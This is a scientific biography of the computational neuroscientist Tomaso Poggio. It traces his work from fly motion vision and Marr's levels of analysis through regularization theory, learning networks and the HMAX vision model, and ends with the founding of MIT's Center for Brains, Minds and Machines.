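# Tomaso Poggio: a scientific biography, from physics in Genoa to MIT and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines

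## Who is Tomaso Poggio, and how did a physicist from Genoa come to study the brain?

Tomaso Poggio, born in Genoa in 1947, is a physicist who became a computational neuroscientist: he studies the brain as a system that computes, and tests mathematical models of it against experiments. He has also worked for decades on the theory of machine learning. He spent the 1970s at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1981. He still runs a laboratory there, according to Michalowski (2026), in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*. His main posts and dates are:

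- 1971: doctorate in physics, University of Genoa
- 1971–1981: researcher at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen
- 1981: associate professor with tenure at MIT, in the psychology department and the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- 1988: Whitaker Professor in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences
- 2000: member of MIT's new McGovern Institute for Brain Research
- 2002: Eugene McDermott Professor at MIT
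- 2013: founding director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which the US National Science Foundation funded until 2025

Sources differ by a year on when Poggio received his doctorate and when he started in Tübingen. Purdue University's short biography, *Tomaso Poggio*, dates the doctorate to 1970. His own department, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, dates it to 1971 and his start in Tübingen to 1972. Poggio himself says he arrived in September 1971, in *Tomaso A. Poggio* (2014), his chapter in volume 8 of *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*. The timeline above uses his date because it is the most specific.

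### Genoa

The chapter is nearly the only source on Poggio's youth and education, so what follows about Genoa relies on his own account. Nobody in his family had been an academic. His father owned a textile business, and his maternal grandfather, who had started companies in Italy, Argentina and Brazil, advised him not to waste too much time on study. Poggio read the family's encyclopedias anyway. Einstein became his hero, and wondering what had made Einstein a genius led him to ask how the brain works and whether one could build intelligent machines to solve the problems that excited him, such as time travel.

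When Poggio had to choose a subject at the University of Genoa, he wanted to study information and the brain. The options were electrical engineering for information, which looked boring to him, and biology for the brain, which he remembers as "just ancient zoology". He chose physics, which had good teachers, including a former student of Enrico Fermi, and offered broad training in applied mathematics. Two mathematicians almost talked him into switching to their department.

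He stayed, and chose Antonio Borsellino, a particle physicist who had moved into biophysics, as his adviser. Borsellino brought him to a conference in Erice, Sicily, that was mainly about artificial membranes. Poggio found the topic too close to biochemistry and wrote his thesis on coherent optics instead, which uses light whose waves keep in step, such as a laser's, to store and process information. The best-known example is holography. A hologram records the interference between two light waves, and shining one of them through the recording reproduces the other. Borsellino took him to meet Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, at a house near Rome. Poggio recalls that Gabor had just won the Nobel Prize. But Gabor won it in late 1971, when Poggio, by his own dating, was already in Germany, so he has probably combined two memories.

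Poggio does not think much of his thesis, and says the Italian degree of the time left little room for one. But one chapter showed that the mathematics of holography corresponds formally to that of correlation, the operation of multiplying two signals and averaging the product. Borsellino had a friend in Tübingen, Werner Reichardt, who had used a correlation model to explain how insects see motion. Borsellino told Poggio to apply for a fellowship from the European Molecular Biology Organization and go to see Reichardt. At the end of the two-week visit, Reichardt offered him a one-year job, and Poggio stayed for ten years.

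### What Reichardt had already done

Reichardt was also a physicist. During the Second World War, he met Bernhard Hassenstein, a future biologist, when both were serving at radio stations. Barely 20 years old, they decided to start an institute one day that would join physics and biology. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics opened in 1968, with Reichardt as one of its directors. He chose the fly as its experimental animal because the fly's brain, with about a million neurons, is roughly halfway on a logarithmic scale between a single-celled organism and a human. Flies also do interesting things with what they see, which a physicist could hope to describe with equations.

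In the 1950s, while Poggio was still a schoolboy, Hassenstein and Reichardt devised the model that later brought him to Tübingen. They worked with a beetle, *Chlorophanus*, which tends to turn with its surroundings when they move. They glued the beetle to a rod so that it could not turn its body, head or eyes, and gave it a lightweight globe of Y-shaped junctions to hold. As the beetle "walked", the globe rotated under its feet, and at each junction the beetle had to choose left or right. The proportion of left and right choices measured how strongly it was trying to turn.

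From these choices they worked out what the beetle's motion detector must compute. It needs at least two light sensors, A and B, looking at neighbouring points. Delay the signal from one by a short time τ, multiply it by the undelayed signal from the other, do the same the other way round, and subtract:

R = A(t − τ)·B(t) − A(t)·B(t − τ), averaged over time.

Suppose the sensors look 2 degrees apart and the delay is 20 milliseconds. A thin bright line moving at 100 degrees per second takes 20 milliseconds to get from A to B. The delayed signal from A therefore arrives at the multiplier exactly when B responds, and the product A(t − τ)·B(t) is large. In the other product, the delay puts B's signal 40 milliseconds behind A's, so the two don't overlap. R is therefore positive. If the line moves from B to A, R is negative. At 10 degrees per second the crossing takes 200 milliseconds, so the brief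 pulses don't overlap in either product and R is close to zero. A line darker than its background gives the same results as a brighter one, because the product of two negative signals is positive.

The mathematics gives some results that would be hard to guess from watching beetles. If the line is replaced with a regular pattern of stripes, of wavelength λ, whose brightness rises and falls ω/2π times per second at each sensor, the average response is proportional to sin(2πΔ/λ)·sin(ωτ), where Δ is the distance between the sensors. The speed that produces the strongest response now depends on the width of the stripes. With a 20-millisecond delay, the response peaks at 12.5 stripes per second, which is 100 degrees per second for stripes 8 degrees wide and 200 for stripes twice as wide. For stripes between 2 and 4 degrees wide, the sign flips, and an animal that relied on this one detector would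 turn the wrong way. According to Poggio's chapter, experimenters confirmed the model's counterintuitive predictions one by one, and the model holds in many species.

### What Reichardt and Poggio added

Motion detection explains how a fly could sense that something moved, but not where the fly will go. Reichardt had found that flies fixate, meaning that they turn towards small dark objects and keep them straight ahead, and he had built a flight simulator to study this. The fly hangs from a very sensitive torque meter developed by his colleague Karl Götz, and can beat its wings but not turn. The meter measures how hard the fly tries to turn, and the apparatus rotates the visual surroundings accordingly, so that the fly sees what it would see in free flight.

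Between 1971 and 1975 Reichardt and Poggio turned the measurements into a theory. Call ψ the angle between the fly's heading and the object. The turning force has a part D(ψ) that depends on where the object is, a part that depends on how fast its image moves across the eye, and some random noise N(t). For an object that stands still, and leaving out the fly's small inertia, the theory comes down to

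(k + r)·dψ/dt = −D(ψ) + N(t),

where k is the friction of the air and r the strength of the fly's response to image motion. The motion response works like extra friction and steadies the flight. D(ψ) pulls the angle back towards zero, which is fixation. If the object moves, as another fly does, the same reasoning predicts that the pursuer will trail it by an angle just large enough for D(ψ) to supply the turning force it needs.

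Poggio reports that the equations, with terms measured on tethered flies, predicted the path of one fly chasing another in free flight, a much harder test than fitting the tethered-fly data. His friend Gadi Geiger found that the theory also predicted how flies respond to the Müller-Lyer figures, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal to people.

There is some independent support for splitting the behaviour into position and motion. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an MIT working paper, summarized recent findings that the two computations seem to draw on different light receptors in the fly's eye, and that certain mutant fruit flies detect motion normally but have trouble with position. (David Marr, its author, was by then working with Poggio, so he was not exactly an outsider.)

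In 1974 Reichardt discovered that a fly can pick out an object by motion alone. A fly ignores a randomly textured stripe in front of an equally textured background, but turns towards the stripe when it moves relative to the background. Reichardt and Poggio spent much of the next four years studying how the fly does this. In their model, neighbouring motion detectors inhibit one another, so that uniform motion cancels and only the places where the motion changes, the edges of the object, stand out. They also graded such computations by how many inputs have to be multiplied together. Sensing motion takes two, as in the formula for R, while separating an object from its background by relative motion takes four.

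They used the model to sketch the circuit that the fly would need. Other researchers, including K. Hausen and R. Hengstenberg, later recorded from several neurons that corresponded to boxes in the sketch. Poggio calls the results "broadly consistent" with the model. The recordings also revealed anatomical and biophysical detail that could not have been learned by watching flies turn.

### Marr and the levels of analysis

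Poggio met Marr in the fall of 1973, when Reichardt took him on a tour of American laboratories. Marr, an Englishman trained in mathematics, was known for a theory of the cerebellum and had moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to work on vision. They exchanged a few words then, and the next spring Marr came to lecture in Erice at Poggio's invitation, where they talked at length over dinner and on the beach. In 1976 Poggio went to MIT for three months, partly, he says, to decide what to do next.

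That visit produced two of the best-known papers of either man's career, and the dates on the MIT memos, May and June 1976, support his account of how fast the work went. The May memo, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, is about what it would mean to understand a brain. In it, Marr and Poggio (1976) held that one needs four kinds of description, each nearly independent of the others: the computation to be performed, the algorithm that performs it, the mechanisms that the algorithm uses, and the hardware. The printed version followed in 1977. Most later accounts, including Marr's book *Vision*, combine the mechanisms and the hardware, which leaves three levels.

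Marr's working paper illustrates the idea with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The transform can be defined in pure mathematics and computed in different ways. A digital computer can use an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform, while a laser and photographic plates can do it optically, all at once. Examining the laser would tell you very little about what the transform is for. Marr thought neuroscientists were in this position with the brain because they knew a good deal about single neurons but had hardly begun to ask what problems the neurons were solving.

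Poggio traces the levels to research on the fly in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012). He and Reichardt had already distinguished circuits, algorithms and behaviour in a 1976 paper. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation, and Poggio says Marr was right. Behaviour has to be observed in a fly, whereas the computation, which is the problem that the behaviour solves, can be analyzed without one. Poggio has been generous with credit for the wider programme, attributing its foundations largely to Marr in *Marr's Approach to Vision* (Poggio, 1981), written within a year of Marr's death.

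### The stereo algorithm

The June memo, Marr and Poggio's *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity* (1976), applied the method to depth perception with two eyes. *Science* published it that October. Each eye sees a slightly different image, and the shift of a point between the two images, its disparity, gives its depth. The difficulty is matching each point in one image to the right point in the other. Béla Julesz of Bell Labs had made this difficulty clear with his random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that each look like noise alone but show a shape floating in depth when each eye views one of them. If a row has ten identical dots in each image, there are 100 possible pairings and at most ten correct ones.

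At the level of computation, Marr and Poggio asked what facts about the world could rule out the false matches, and settled on two. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each dot gets at most one match along a line of sight. And matter holds together, so depth varies smoothly almost everywhere and neighbouring points should have similar disparities. The algorithm applies both rules over and over, in a network with one cell for every combination of position and disparity:

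1. Switch on every cell whose position and disparity correspond to a possible match, true or false.
2. For each cell, count the active cells close by at the same disparity. A high count means the match agrees with its neighbours.
3. Count the active cells on the same lines of sight, which stand for rival matches of the same dots. Multiply this count by a constant, ε, and subtract it.
4. Add the cell's starting value, 1 or 0, so that the original images keep some influence.
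5. If the total reaches a threshold, the cell is on for the next round. Otherwise it is off. Repeat.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ε is 2 and the threshold is 3. A correct match with eight active neighbours and three rivals scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 and stays on. A false match with three neighbours and four rivals scores 3 − 8 + 1 = −4 and goes off, which leaves its rivals with one fewer competitor in the next round. In the example that Marr printed, the network began in disorder and after 14 rounds had cleanly separated a set of squares from their background. It worked on images where dots filled half the area and on some where they filled less than 5%.

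Poggio says that he wrote the equations on a napkin in the MIT cafeteria and that Marr had them running the same evening, in one dimension. He had also claimed that it would be easy to prove that the network always settles down, but the standard methods failed. He turned to a probabilistic analysis, and he and Marr were still struggling with the problem in Tübingen the following year.

The algorithm successfully solved random-dot stereograms without recognizing any objects in them, using only simple excitation and inhibition between cells. But by early 1977, according to Poggio's chapter, psychophysical experiments had apparently already falsified it as a model of human vision, and he and Marr had concluded that a theory of human stereo vision needed to include eye movements, which the algorithm lacks. In his working paper, Marr had listed the role of eye movements as an open question and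 said that the theory was valuable partly because experiments could prove it false.

Within months, Marr and Poggio had a replacement that did not need a network to weed out false matches round by round. *A Theory of Human Stereo Vision*, a memo that the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics lists under 1977, describes the new method. It first filters each image at four scales, from coarse to fine, and marks the points where the filtered signal crosses zero, which tend to be edges. A coarse filter leaves few edges, far apart, so few false matches are possible. The resulting rough depth can guide the eyes until the finer edges line up too.

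In *Marr's vision* (2007), Glennerster reviewed both theories in light of thirty years of neurophysiology. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex respond to false and correct matches alike, as the input cells of the 1976 network should. Cells further along, where the network's output might be expected, respond to larger patches of the image, so the finest detail exists only at the supposed input stage. False matches also persist in at least some of the supposed output areas. Glennerster judged the analogy between the network and the cortex too simple. He thought the later theory's idea of a stored depth map that survives eye movements was still informing the debate, although it is unclear how the brain would hold such a map. Poggio wrote in 2014 that nobody yet fully knew how people do it.

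### Should the levels be separate?

The stereo work can support either side in the argument about levels. Marr and Poggio found the two rules about matter and lines of sight by thinking about the problem, as Marr recommended, and the rules lasted longer than the algorithm. But it took experiments to show which algorithm people use.

Poggio has steadily returned to the experimental side. In his 2012 revision he recalled that he and Reichardt had stressed the need to study a nervous system at all its levels simultaneously in their fly paper, because findings at a higher level suggest the right experiments at a lower one. This point almost vanished from the version with Marr. Marr's message that the levels are largely independent had been important in its day, Poggio wrote, but it was time to emphasize the connections between them. On this view, a theory of vision should make predictions about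 behaviour, algorithms and cells, and be judged by all of them.

He also added two levels on top, learning and evolution. Engineers could now build machines that learn to recognize objects without knowing what algorithm the machines end up using, so he argued that knowing how a system learns had become an explanation in its own right. (In the same note he called deep learning networks "likely to be just a distraction", which now looks wrong.) He printed objections from two colleagues. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it is another subject to analyze at the old levels. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone could give a complete description of a system at the "level" of evolution. Their position is logically stronger, and Poggio more or less conceded this. He said he wanted to capture what scientists now count as understanding.

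Poggio (2021) goes further in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, his preface to a Chinese translation of Marr's book, where he says outright that he does not believe the framework strictly applies to the brain. A software engineer can ignore the hardware because other engineers took care to make that possible, which nobody did for the brain. Pillow (2024), a neuroscientist who prefers to start from data, is harsher on the method itself, arguing that putting the computation first has worked for relatively simple problems, such as locating a sound from its arrival times at the two ears, but has not in general led to progress on the difficult ones.

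### Crick, Koch and the end of the Tübingen years

Marr and Poggio last worked together at length in 1979, when Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, invited them to the Salk Institute in California for a month. Crick was now studying the brain and wanted to know how the architecture of the visual cortex explains what people see. One puzzle was hyperacuity, the ability to detect offsets between lines that are a fraction of the spacing between the eye's light-sensitive cones. The three wondered whether the many neurons in one layer of the visual cortex might fill in the image between the cones' samples. Back in Tübingen, Poggio wrote the mathematical appendix, which extended Shannon's sampling theorem to moving patterns. The theorem gives how densely a signal must be sampled in order to reconstruct it.

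Other sources also support Poggio's account of this episode. *An Information Processing Approach to Understanding the Visual Cortex*, by Crick, Marr and Poggio, addresses this very question. Marr's book *Vision* ends with a dialogue that The Information Philosopher's *David Marr* describes as an imagined conversation among the three men. Poggio calls it a quite faithful account of real conversations, mostly between Crick and Marr. Marr died of leukemia on November 17, 1980, at the age of 35, before the book was published.

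In these years Poggio also began to ask what a single neuron can compute, at first with Vincent Torre, another of Borsellino's students from Genoa. This question became the thesis topic of his first doctoral student, Christof Koch, who had first worked as a technical assistant, writing a program to trace the paths of flies in flight in three dimensions. Poggio was not a professor at the University of Tübingen, so Valentin Braitenberg, one of the institute's directors, became Koch's official adviser. Koch's thesis was on how synapses and the branches of a neuron process information. He finished it a few months after Poggio left for MIT, and then followed him there.

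## What did he work on at MIT before 2013?

To keep Poggio in Tübingen, Reichardt offered him the best position he could, just below director, with the prospect of succeeding him. A Max Planck director had tenure, never had to write a grant proposal and could choose whether to teach. Poggio writes in *Tomaso A. Poggio* that he thought it was "too soon for paradise" and that he and his wife needed to experience competition. In 1980 he decided to move to the psychology department at MIT, where Marr worked. Marr died that November, and Poggio writes that he was "much more alone" when he started in 1981. He had a two-year leave of absence from Tübingen, but he bought a house so that it would not be too easy to go back.

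Poggio had one office in psychology and another in the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He received named chairs in 1988 and 2002, and between those years he became a founding member of the McGovern Institute. He also ran two centers before CBMM. He started the Center for Biological Information Processing with Ellen Hildreth by 1984, when there were few places in the United States to study computational neuroscience. The physicist John Hopfield, whose network model had helped revive interest in neural networks, spent a sabbatical year at the center. Poggio later co-directed the Center for Biological and Computational Learning.

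At first he worked on single neurons and computer vision. With Koch and Torre he studied shunting inhibition, in which a synapse opens channels that hold a neuron's membrane near its resting voltage. Such a synapse has little effect by itself but can cancel excitation that arrives nearby. A single branch of a neuron can therefore compute something close to "this input and not that one". If so, a neuron with many branches is more like a computer chip than like a single transistor.

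### Vision as an ill-posed problem

Poggio describes his first three years at MIT as productive but "somewhat directionless". That changed on a trip to Genoa, when Torre introduced him to Mario Bertero, who worked on inverse problems. Computing the image that a scene will produce is a direct problem and fairly easy. Vision has to solve the inverse problem of recovering the scene from the image. In *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, Poggio and Torre (1984) called early vision "inverse optics" and argued that most of its problems are ill-posed, meaning that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change greatly with small changes in the data. For example, a flat picture of a cube and a real cube can produce the same image.

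The Russian mathematician Andrei Tikhonov had developed a remedy in the 1960s, called regularization. Suppose that z is the unknown scene, y is the data, and A is the known process that turns one into the other. As Poggio and Hurlbert (1984), in *Associative Learning of Standard Regularizing Operators in Early Vision*, explained, one looks for the z that minimizes

||Az − y||² + λ||Pz||².

The first term measures how badly the proposed scene fits the data. The second penalizes scenes that are physically unlikely. Usually P measures how quickly z changes from place to place, so rough surfaces are penalized more than smooth ones. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

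For example, suppose the measured depths of three neighbouring points on a surface are 0 at the first and 4 at the third, with no measurement at the middle one. Without the penalty, the middle depth could be anything. If the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring depths, and λ is 1, the best solution is 1, 2, 3. A very small λ gives almost exactly 0, 2, 4, and a very large one makes all three depths about 2.

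Poggio now had a mathematical reason for the rules that he and Marr had used for stereo vision. The assumption that depth varies smoothly made an ill-posed problem solvable. Several existing algorithms for computing motion, reconstructing surfaces and recovering shape from shading turned out to be forms of regularization too. Eric Grimson had already brought the technique into computer vision in 1981, and Poggio says his own group's main contribution was to recognize that these problems were all ill-posed. *Computational vision and regularization theory* (Poggio, Torre and Koch, 1985) presented this view to a wide audience in *Nature*, after a neural network conference had rejected it.

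In *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision*, Poggio and Koch also used the mathematics to identify a class of analog electrical networks that could solve the computational problem. Poggio wondered whether neurons might do something similar.

But smoothness is often the wrong assumption. If the first and third points in the example belong to different objects, there is no surface at depth 2 between them, and the method has invented one. With his student José Marroquin and the engineer Sanjoy Mitter, Poggio tried to fix this using Markov random fields, probabilistic models that can include explicit breaks between neighbouring points. He found them brittle, because the results depended heavily on the choice of parameters. They worked best for combining colour, motion and depth to find the edges of objects. (His daughter's teddy bear demonstrated this on the cover of *Science*.)

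### From vision to learning

When the penalty has the squared form above, the best z is the data multiplied by a fixed matrix. Poggio and Hurlbert pointed out that a system could therefore learn the matrix from images paired with correct answers, without anyone writing down the penalty. They tried this on colour vision. A red apple looks red at noon and under a lamp, although the light reaching the eye is quite different, so the visual system must discount the illumination. In toy problems their system learned to do this reasonably well, and the filter it learned closely resembled an algorithm that Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, had designed by hand.

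In 1988 Poggio read a paper by David Broomhead and David Lowe on radial basis functions, a way to draw a smooth surface through scattered points by adding up bumps, one centered on each point. He saw that learning from examples was the same problem. He worked this out with Federico Girosi, who had just joined the group and was, by Poggio's account, the more careful mathematician. Their memo, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989), was still Poggio's most cited publication in 2014.

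Poggio and Girosi compared learning to reconstructing a surface. Each example is a known height at one location, and generalizing means estimating the height somewhere else. Infinitely many surfaces pass through the known points, so learning is ill-posed, and choosing one surface requires an assumption about the world. If the assumption is wrong, learning fails. They gave the example of a telephone directory, where knowing a thousand people's numbers does not help with the next person's because similar names do not have similar numbers.

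If the assumption is smoothness, regularization gives an explicit solution. Leaving out a polynomial term that some penalties require, it is

f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with c = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar a new input x is to the stored example xᵢ. The penalty determines the kernel, and one choice of penalty gives the bell curve. In the second formula, K is the table of similarities between all pairs of examples, I is the identity matrix and y lists the correct answers.

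Suppose two examples have correct answers 1 and 0, each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, and λ is 0.5. Then K + λI has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and solving for the weights gives c = (0.75, −0.25). The function equals 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 at the first example and 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.125 at the second. Both values miss their targets by design, because λ limits how closely the function fits the data. With λ at zero, the weights would be about 1.33 and −0.67, and the function would fit the data exactly, including any noise.

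The formula can be drawn as a network with one hidden layer, which has one unit for each example. Unlike in most neural networks, nothing has to be learned between the input and the hidden units, because the examples determine what each unit responds to. Computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of examples, so twice as many examples take about eight times as long, and Poggio and Girosi already considered 3,000 points formidable. They proposed using fewer units and letting their centers move during training. This made the method practical for larger problems, but training could now get stuck in a solution that was only locally the best, as it could in the neural networks of the time.

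### The argument about neural networks

Those networks were very fashionable at the time. Backpropagation, popularized in 1986, adjusts the connections in a layered network by working backwards from its errors. Poggio was skeptical, and thought that ideas about intelligence came back about once a generation, like flu epidemics. At a meeting in Snowbird, Utah, he challenged Geoffrey Hinton, one of the leading advocates of neural networks, saying that there was nothing magical about neurons, that "neural networks" was a sexy name for statistics, and that the field would end up as part of statistics. A footnote in the 1989 memo suggests calling many neural networks "Non-Neural-Networks" because they had so little to do with biological neurons.

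Some evidence supported his view. The memo cites David Wolpert's finding that a crude version of radial basis functions did better than NETtalk, a celebrated network that learned to pronounce English, on NETtalk's own task. And in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property* (1989), Girosi and Poggio proved that regularization networks have a property that backpropagation-type networks lack. A regularization network always has a single best setting for approximating a given function, while a backpropagation-type network may have none, because some other setting can always get a little closer.

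In 2014 Poggio judged that he had been "mostly right" and said his mistake was to miss how important a good metaphor is for attracting good people to a field. This judgment seems too generous. He was right that learning networks are a form of function approximation, and Girosi, Jones and Poggio, in *Regularization Theory and Neural Networks Architectures*, later extended the regularization framework to cover some neural networks along with many standard statistical models. But you can know that two methods belong to the same mathematical family without knowing which will work better with a thousand times more data and computing power. The best-approximation theorem is correct, but engineers have done very well with networks that lack the property. Neural networks also do not look like a passing epidemic, since deep networks became the basis of most current AI.

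### Prediction, faces and money

Poggio kept returning to the theory of learning. In 2000, he showed with Theodoros Evgeniou and Massimiliano Pontil that support vector machines, then among the most popular learning methods, are a special case of regularization.

He also wondered why regularization seemed to make solutions both stable and good at prediction. In a 2004 paper in *Nature*, Poggio, Sayan Mukherjee, Partha Niyogi and Ryan Rifkin proved that a method that chooses the function with the smallest error on the examples will predict new data reliably if and only if small changes in the examples, such as leaving one out, barely change the result. Poggio was proud of the theorem and complained that scientists had largely ignored it.

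Others in the group applied learning to images. Kah-Kay Sung built one of the first systems that learned to detect faces, and Constantine Papageorgiou built a pedestrian detector that ran on a PC in the trunk of an experimental Mercedes. In 2002, Tony Ezzat's system, Mary101, could produce video of a real person saying things they had never said, and naive viewers could not tell it from genuine footage. The *Boston Globe* put the work on its front page and stressed the ethical questions, which at first annoyed Poggio.

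His early business work came through the same group of people. MIT paid him less than Tübingen had, so he consulted for Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel supercomputers that filed for bankruptcy in 1994. The start-up nFX used his group's learning methods to generate drawings from a few examples, but its investors lost money when it was sold to Adobe. PHZ, a trading firm he founded with Jim Hutchinson and Xiru Zhang, did better and eventually managed almost a billion dollars. It closed after Lehman Brothers, its broker for European trades, went bankrupt while holding much of PHZ's trading capital.

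### HMAX

Poggio's best-known work on the brain from this period began in 1990, when he and Shimon Edelman showed that a network could recognize a bent paper clip from new angles by storing a few views of it and interpolating between them. The standard view was that the brain needs a three-dimensional model of an object to recognize it. Experiments on people by Edelman and Heinrich Bülthoff supported the idea that the brain stores views instead, and Poggio pestered the physiologist Nikos Logothetis until he tested it in monkeys. Logothetis found neurons that were tuned to particular views of the paper clips and tolerated changes in the object's position and size. The neurons were near the top of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition.

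The group's face detector handled changes in position by sliding a window across the image and checking each location in turn, which seemed an unlikely thing for a brain to do. Around 1997, while running on a beach in California, Poggio thought of an alternative. Many copies of a detector would cover different places at once, and a unit above them would pass on the strongest response. That unit would respond to the feature wherever it appeared. Repeating this over larger and larger regions would allow the system to recognize a whole object even when it moved. His student Max Riesenhuber made the idea work, and in 1999 they published the model, which later became known as HMAX. Kunihiko Fukushima had built a similar system, the Neocognitron, much earlier, but Poggio says they did not know about it at the time.

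The model alternates two kinds of unit, named after the simple and complex cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had described in the visual cortex. A simple, or S, unit compares its inputs x with a stored template w and responds most when they match exactly:

y = exp(−Σ(wⱼ − xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how exact the match has to be. A complex, or C, unit takes the maximum of its inputs. If three detectors for a vertical edge give 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the C unit gives 0.9. If the edge moves and the responses become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, it still gives 0.9. Adding the inputs would also survive the move, but a sum cannot tell one clear edge from several faint ones.

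In the version that Serre, Oliva and Poggio (2007), in *A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization*, tested against people, the main route from image to answer is:

1. S1 units filter a gray image of 256 by 256 pixels for bars and edges, in four orientations and several sizes.
2. C1 units take the maximum over S1 units with the same orientation but slightly different positions and sizes.
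3. S2 units match combinations of C1 outputs, such as two bars that form a corner.
4. C2 units take the maximum over S2 units that have the same template.
5. S3 and C3 units do the same again for more complex shapes and larger regions.
6. S4 units match the result against stored views of whole training images.
7. A final unit adds up the S4 responses with learned weights and answers "animal" if the total is positive.

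Only the last two steps depend on the task. The templates in the middle layers come from unlabeled patches of natural images. The top of the model is a weighted sum of bell-shaped units centered on examples, with a penalty on large weights. It is very nearly the network from Poggio and Girosi's memo, placed on top of a model of the visual cortex.

The experiment used 600 photographs without animals and 600 with them, ranging from close-ups of heads to small animals in cluttered landscapes. Each of 24 people saw an image for 20 milliseconds, then a blank screen for 30 and a noise pattern for 80, and pressed a "yes" or "no" key to report whether the image contained an animal. The noise was meant to interrupt processing before signals from higher visual areas could travel back down, since the model has only a forward path. The model's final stage was trained on half of the images and tested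 on the other half, over 20 random splits.

People were right 80% of the time and the model 82%. This match is not very strong evidence by itself, because changing the timing changes the human score. It matters more that people and the model tended to do worse on the same images, with a correlation across individual images of 0.60 to 0.84, depending on the distance of the animal. The model also handled images turned sideways or upside down about as well as people did, without retraining. Still, the two disagreed strikingly on some images. The model labeled one picture an animal in every run, while only 25% of people did, and recognized another in 10% of runs, while 71% of people did.

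Serre and colleagues reported that people beat the model when the noise pattern came more than 80 milliseconds after the start of the image, or not at all. The model also got much worse as clutter increased. They suspected that the brain's many backward connections help people in these cases, and an early extension of the model that used such connections to focus attention on the animal did improve the results. The experiment therefore supports HMAX only as an account of the first moments of seeing.

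Poggio recalls that HMAX was the first model he had seen that both captured what was known about a part of the brain and outperformed engineered systems. Deep networks, which learn the features in all their layers for the task, have since overtaken it, and researchers now test them in much the same way. In *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, 26 people sorted images into five categories after seeing each for 25 milliseconds, followed 25 milliseconds later by noise. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, from 2026, also compares people with deep networks, using masked images shown for 50 or 200 milliseconds.

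Poggio found it "embarrassing" that he didn't know why HMAX worked, and this bothered him more than competition did. His attempt at a theory with the mathematician Steve Smale produced a clean formulation "but little more". In 2011 he started again from the idea that the main purpose of the ventral stream is to cancel out changes such as shifts in position and viewpoint. He asked Joel Leibo to check how well a simple classifier could tell dogs from cats after seeing one example of each. Normally it would do no better than chance, but if someone first converted every image to the same standard viewpoint, it performed quite well. Nobody converts images for a child, so Poggio proposed that the visual system learns to discount such changes during development.

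## What was the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, and did its bet pay off?

While Poggio was starting over on the theory of the ventral stream, he was also organizing a joint effort by brain scientists and computer scientists to study intelligence. He and Joshua Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist, proposed it when Rafael Reif, then MIT's provost, challenged the faculty to come up with new ideas, according to MIT News' *Artificial-intelligence research revives its old ambitions*. Work on the project, called the MIT Intelligence Initiative, began in 2008 with money from the School of Science. It formally launched in May 2011, at a symposium called "Brains, Minds and Machines" during the university's 150th anniversary.

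Poggio then took the idea to the National Science Foundation (NSF). In September 2013 NSF awarded the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) $25 million over five years, with Poggio as director. It was one of three new centers in that round. CBMM effectively replaced the Center for Biological and Computational Learning, which the Poggio Lab says also started with NSF support in 1992.

In their proposal, online as MIT's *Project Personnel*, the applicants admitted that researchers had tried to unite these fields at least twice before, in the 1960s and the mid-1980s. They thought a new attempt could do better because computers were approaching the brain's raw processing power, experimenters could now switch small circuits of neurons on and off, and learning theory and statistics gave the fields a common mathematical language. They also promised robots to care for the old and a revolution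 in schooling, among other benefits, but added that all this would take decades.

### How the center worked

The center started with 20 faculty members. Ten were from MIT and five from Harvard, and the rest came from Cornell, Rockefeller, Stanford, the University of California at Los Angeles and the Allen Institute for Brain Science. It had international partners in Germany, Italy, Israel, India and Hong Kong, and nine industrial partners: Google, Microsoft, IBM, Boston Dynamics, Willow Garage, Rethink Robotics, DeepMind, Mobileye and Orcam. The proposal's list of key personnel included many of Poggio's old collaborators, among them Koch, Logothetis, Bülthoff and Smale. Students and postdocs were to have joint advisers, preferably from different fields.

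The research had four themes:

- **Development.** Infants seem to know something about how objects move and what people intend by the age of three months. Tenenbaum and others planned to model this as probabilistic inference, in which the infant works back from what it sees to the likeliest cause. They would test the models by showing infants simple scenes, such as triangles and circles that seem to chase or help each other, and measuring how long the infants looked.
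- **Circuits.** Neurobiologists, led by the Harvard group, would study the neural circuits that intelligence depends on.
- **Integration.** AI researchers mostly treated vision, language and movement as separate problems. Patrick Winston, the center's research coordinator, liked to point out that people will label both a man with a glass at his lips and a cat catching drops from a faucet as "drinking". The images look nothing alike, but they tell the same story.
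- **Social intelligence.** This covered how people understand and deal with one another.

Poggio also led a fifth effort, "Enabling Theory", which was supposed to give the other four a common mathematical basis.

The center also ran a three-week summer course each August in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for doctoral students and postdocs. It had 35 students in 2022, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President 2022–2023* (2023). In a video that CBMM (2025) posted about its own history, Mengmi Zhang says about 300 candidates competed for 30-odd places. Students worked on projects outside their own field, and one group tried to control a drone with electrical signals from the brain.

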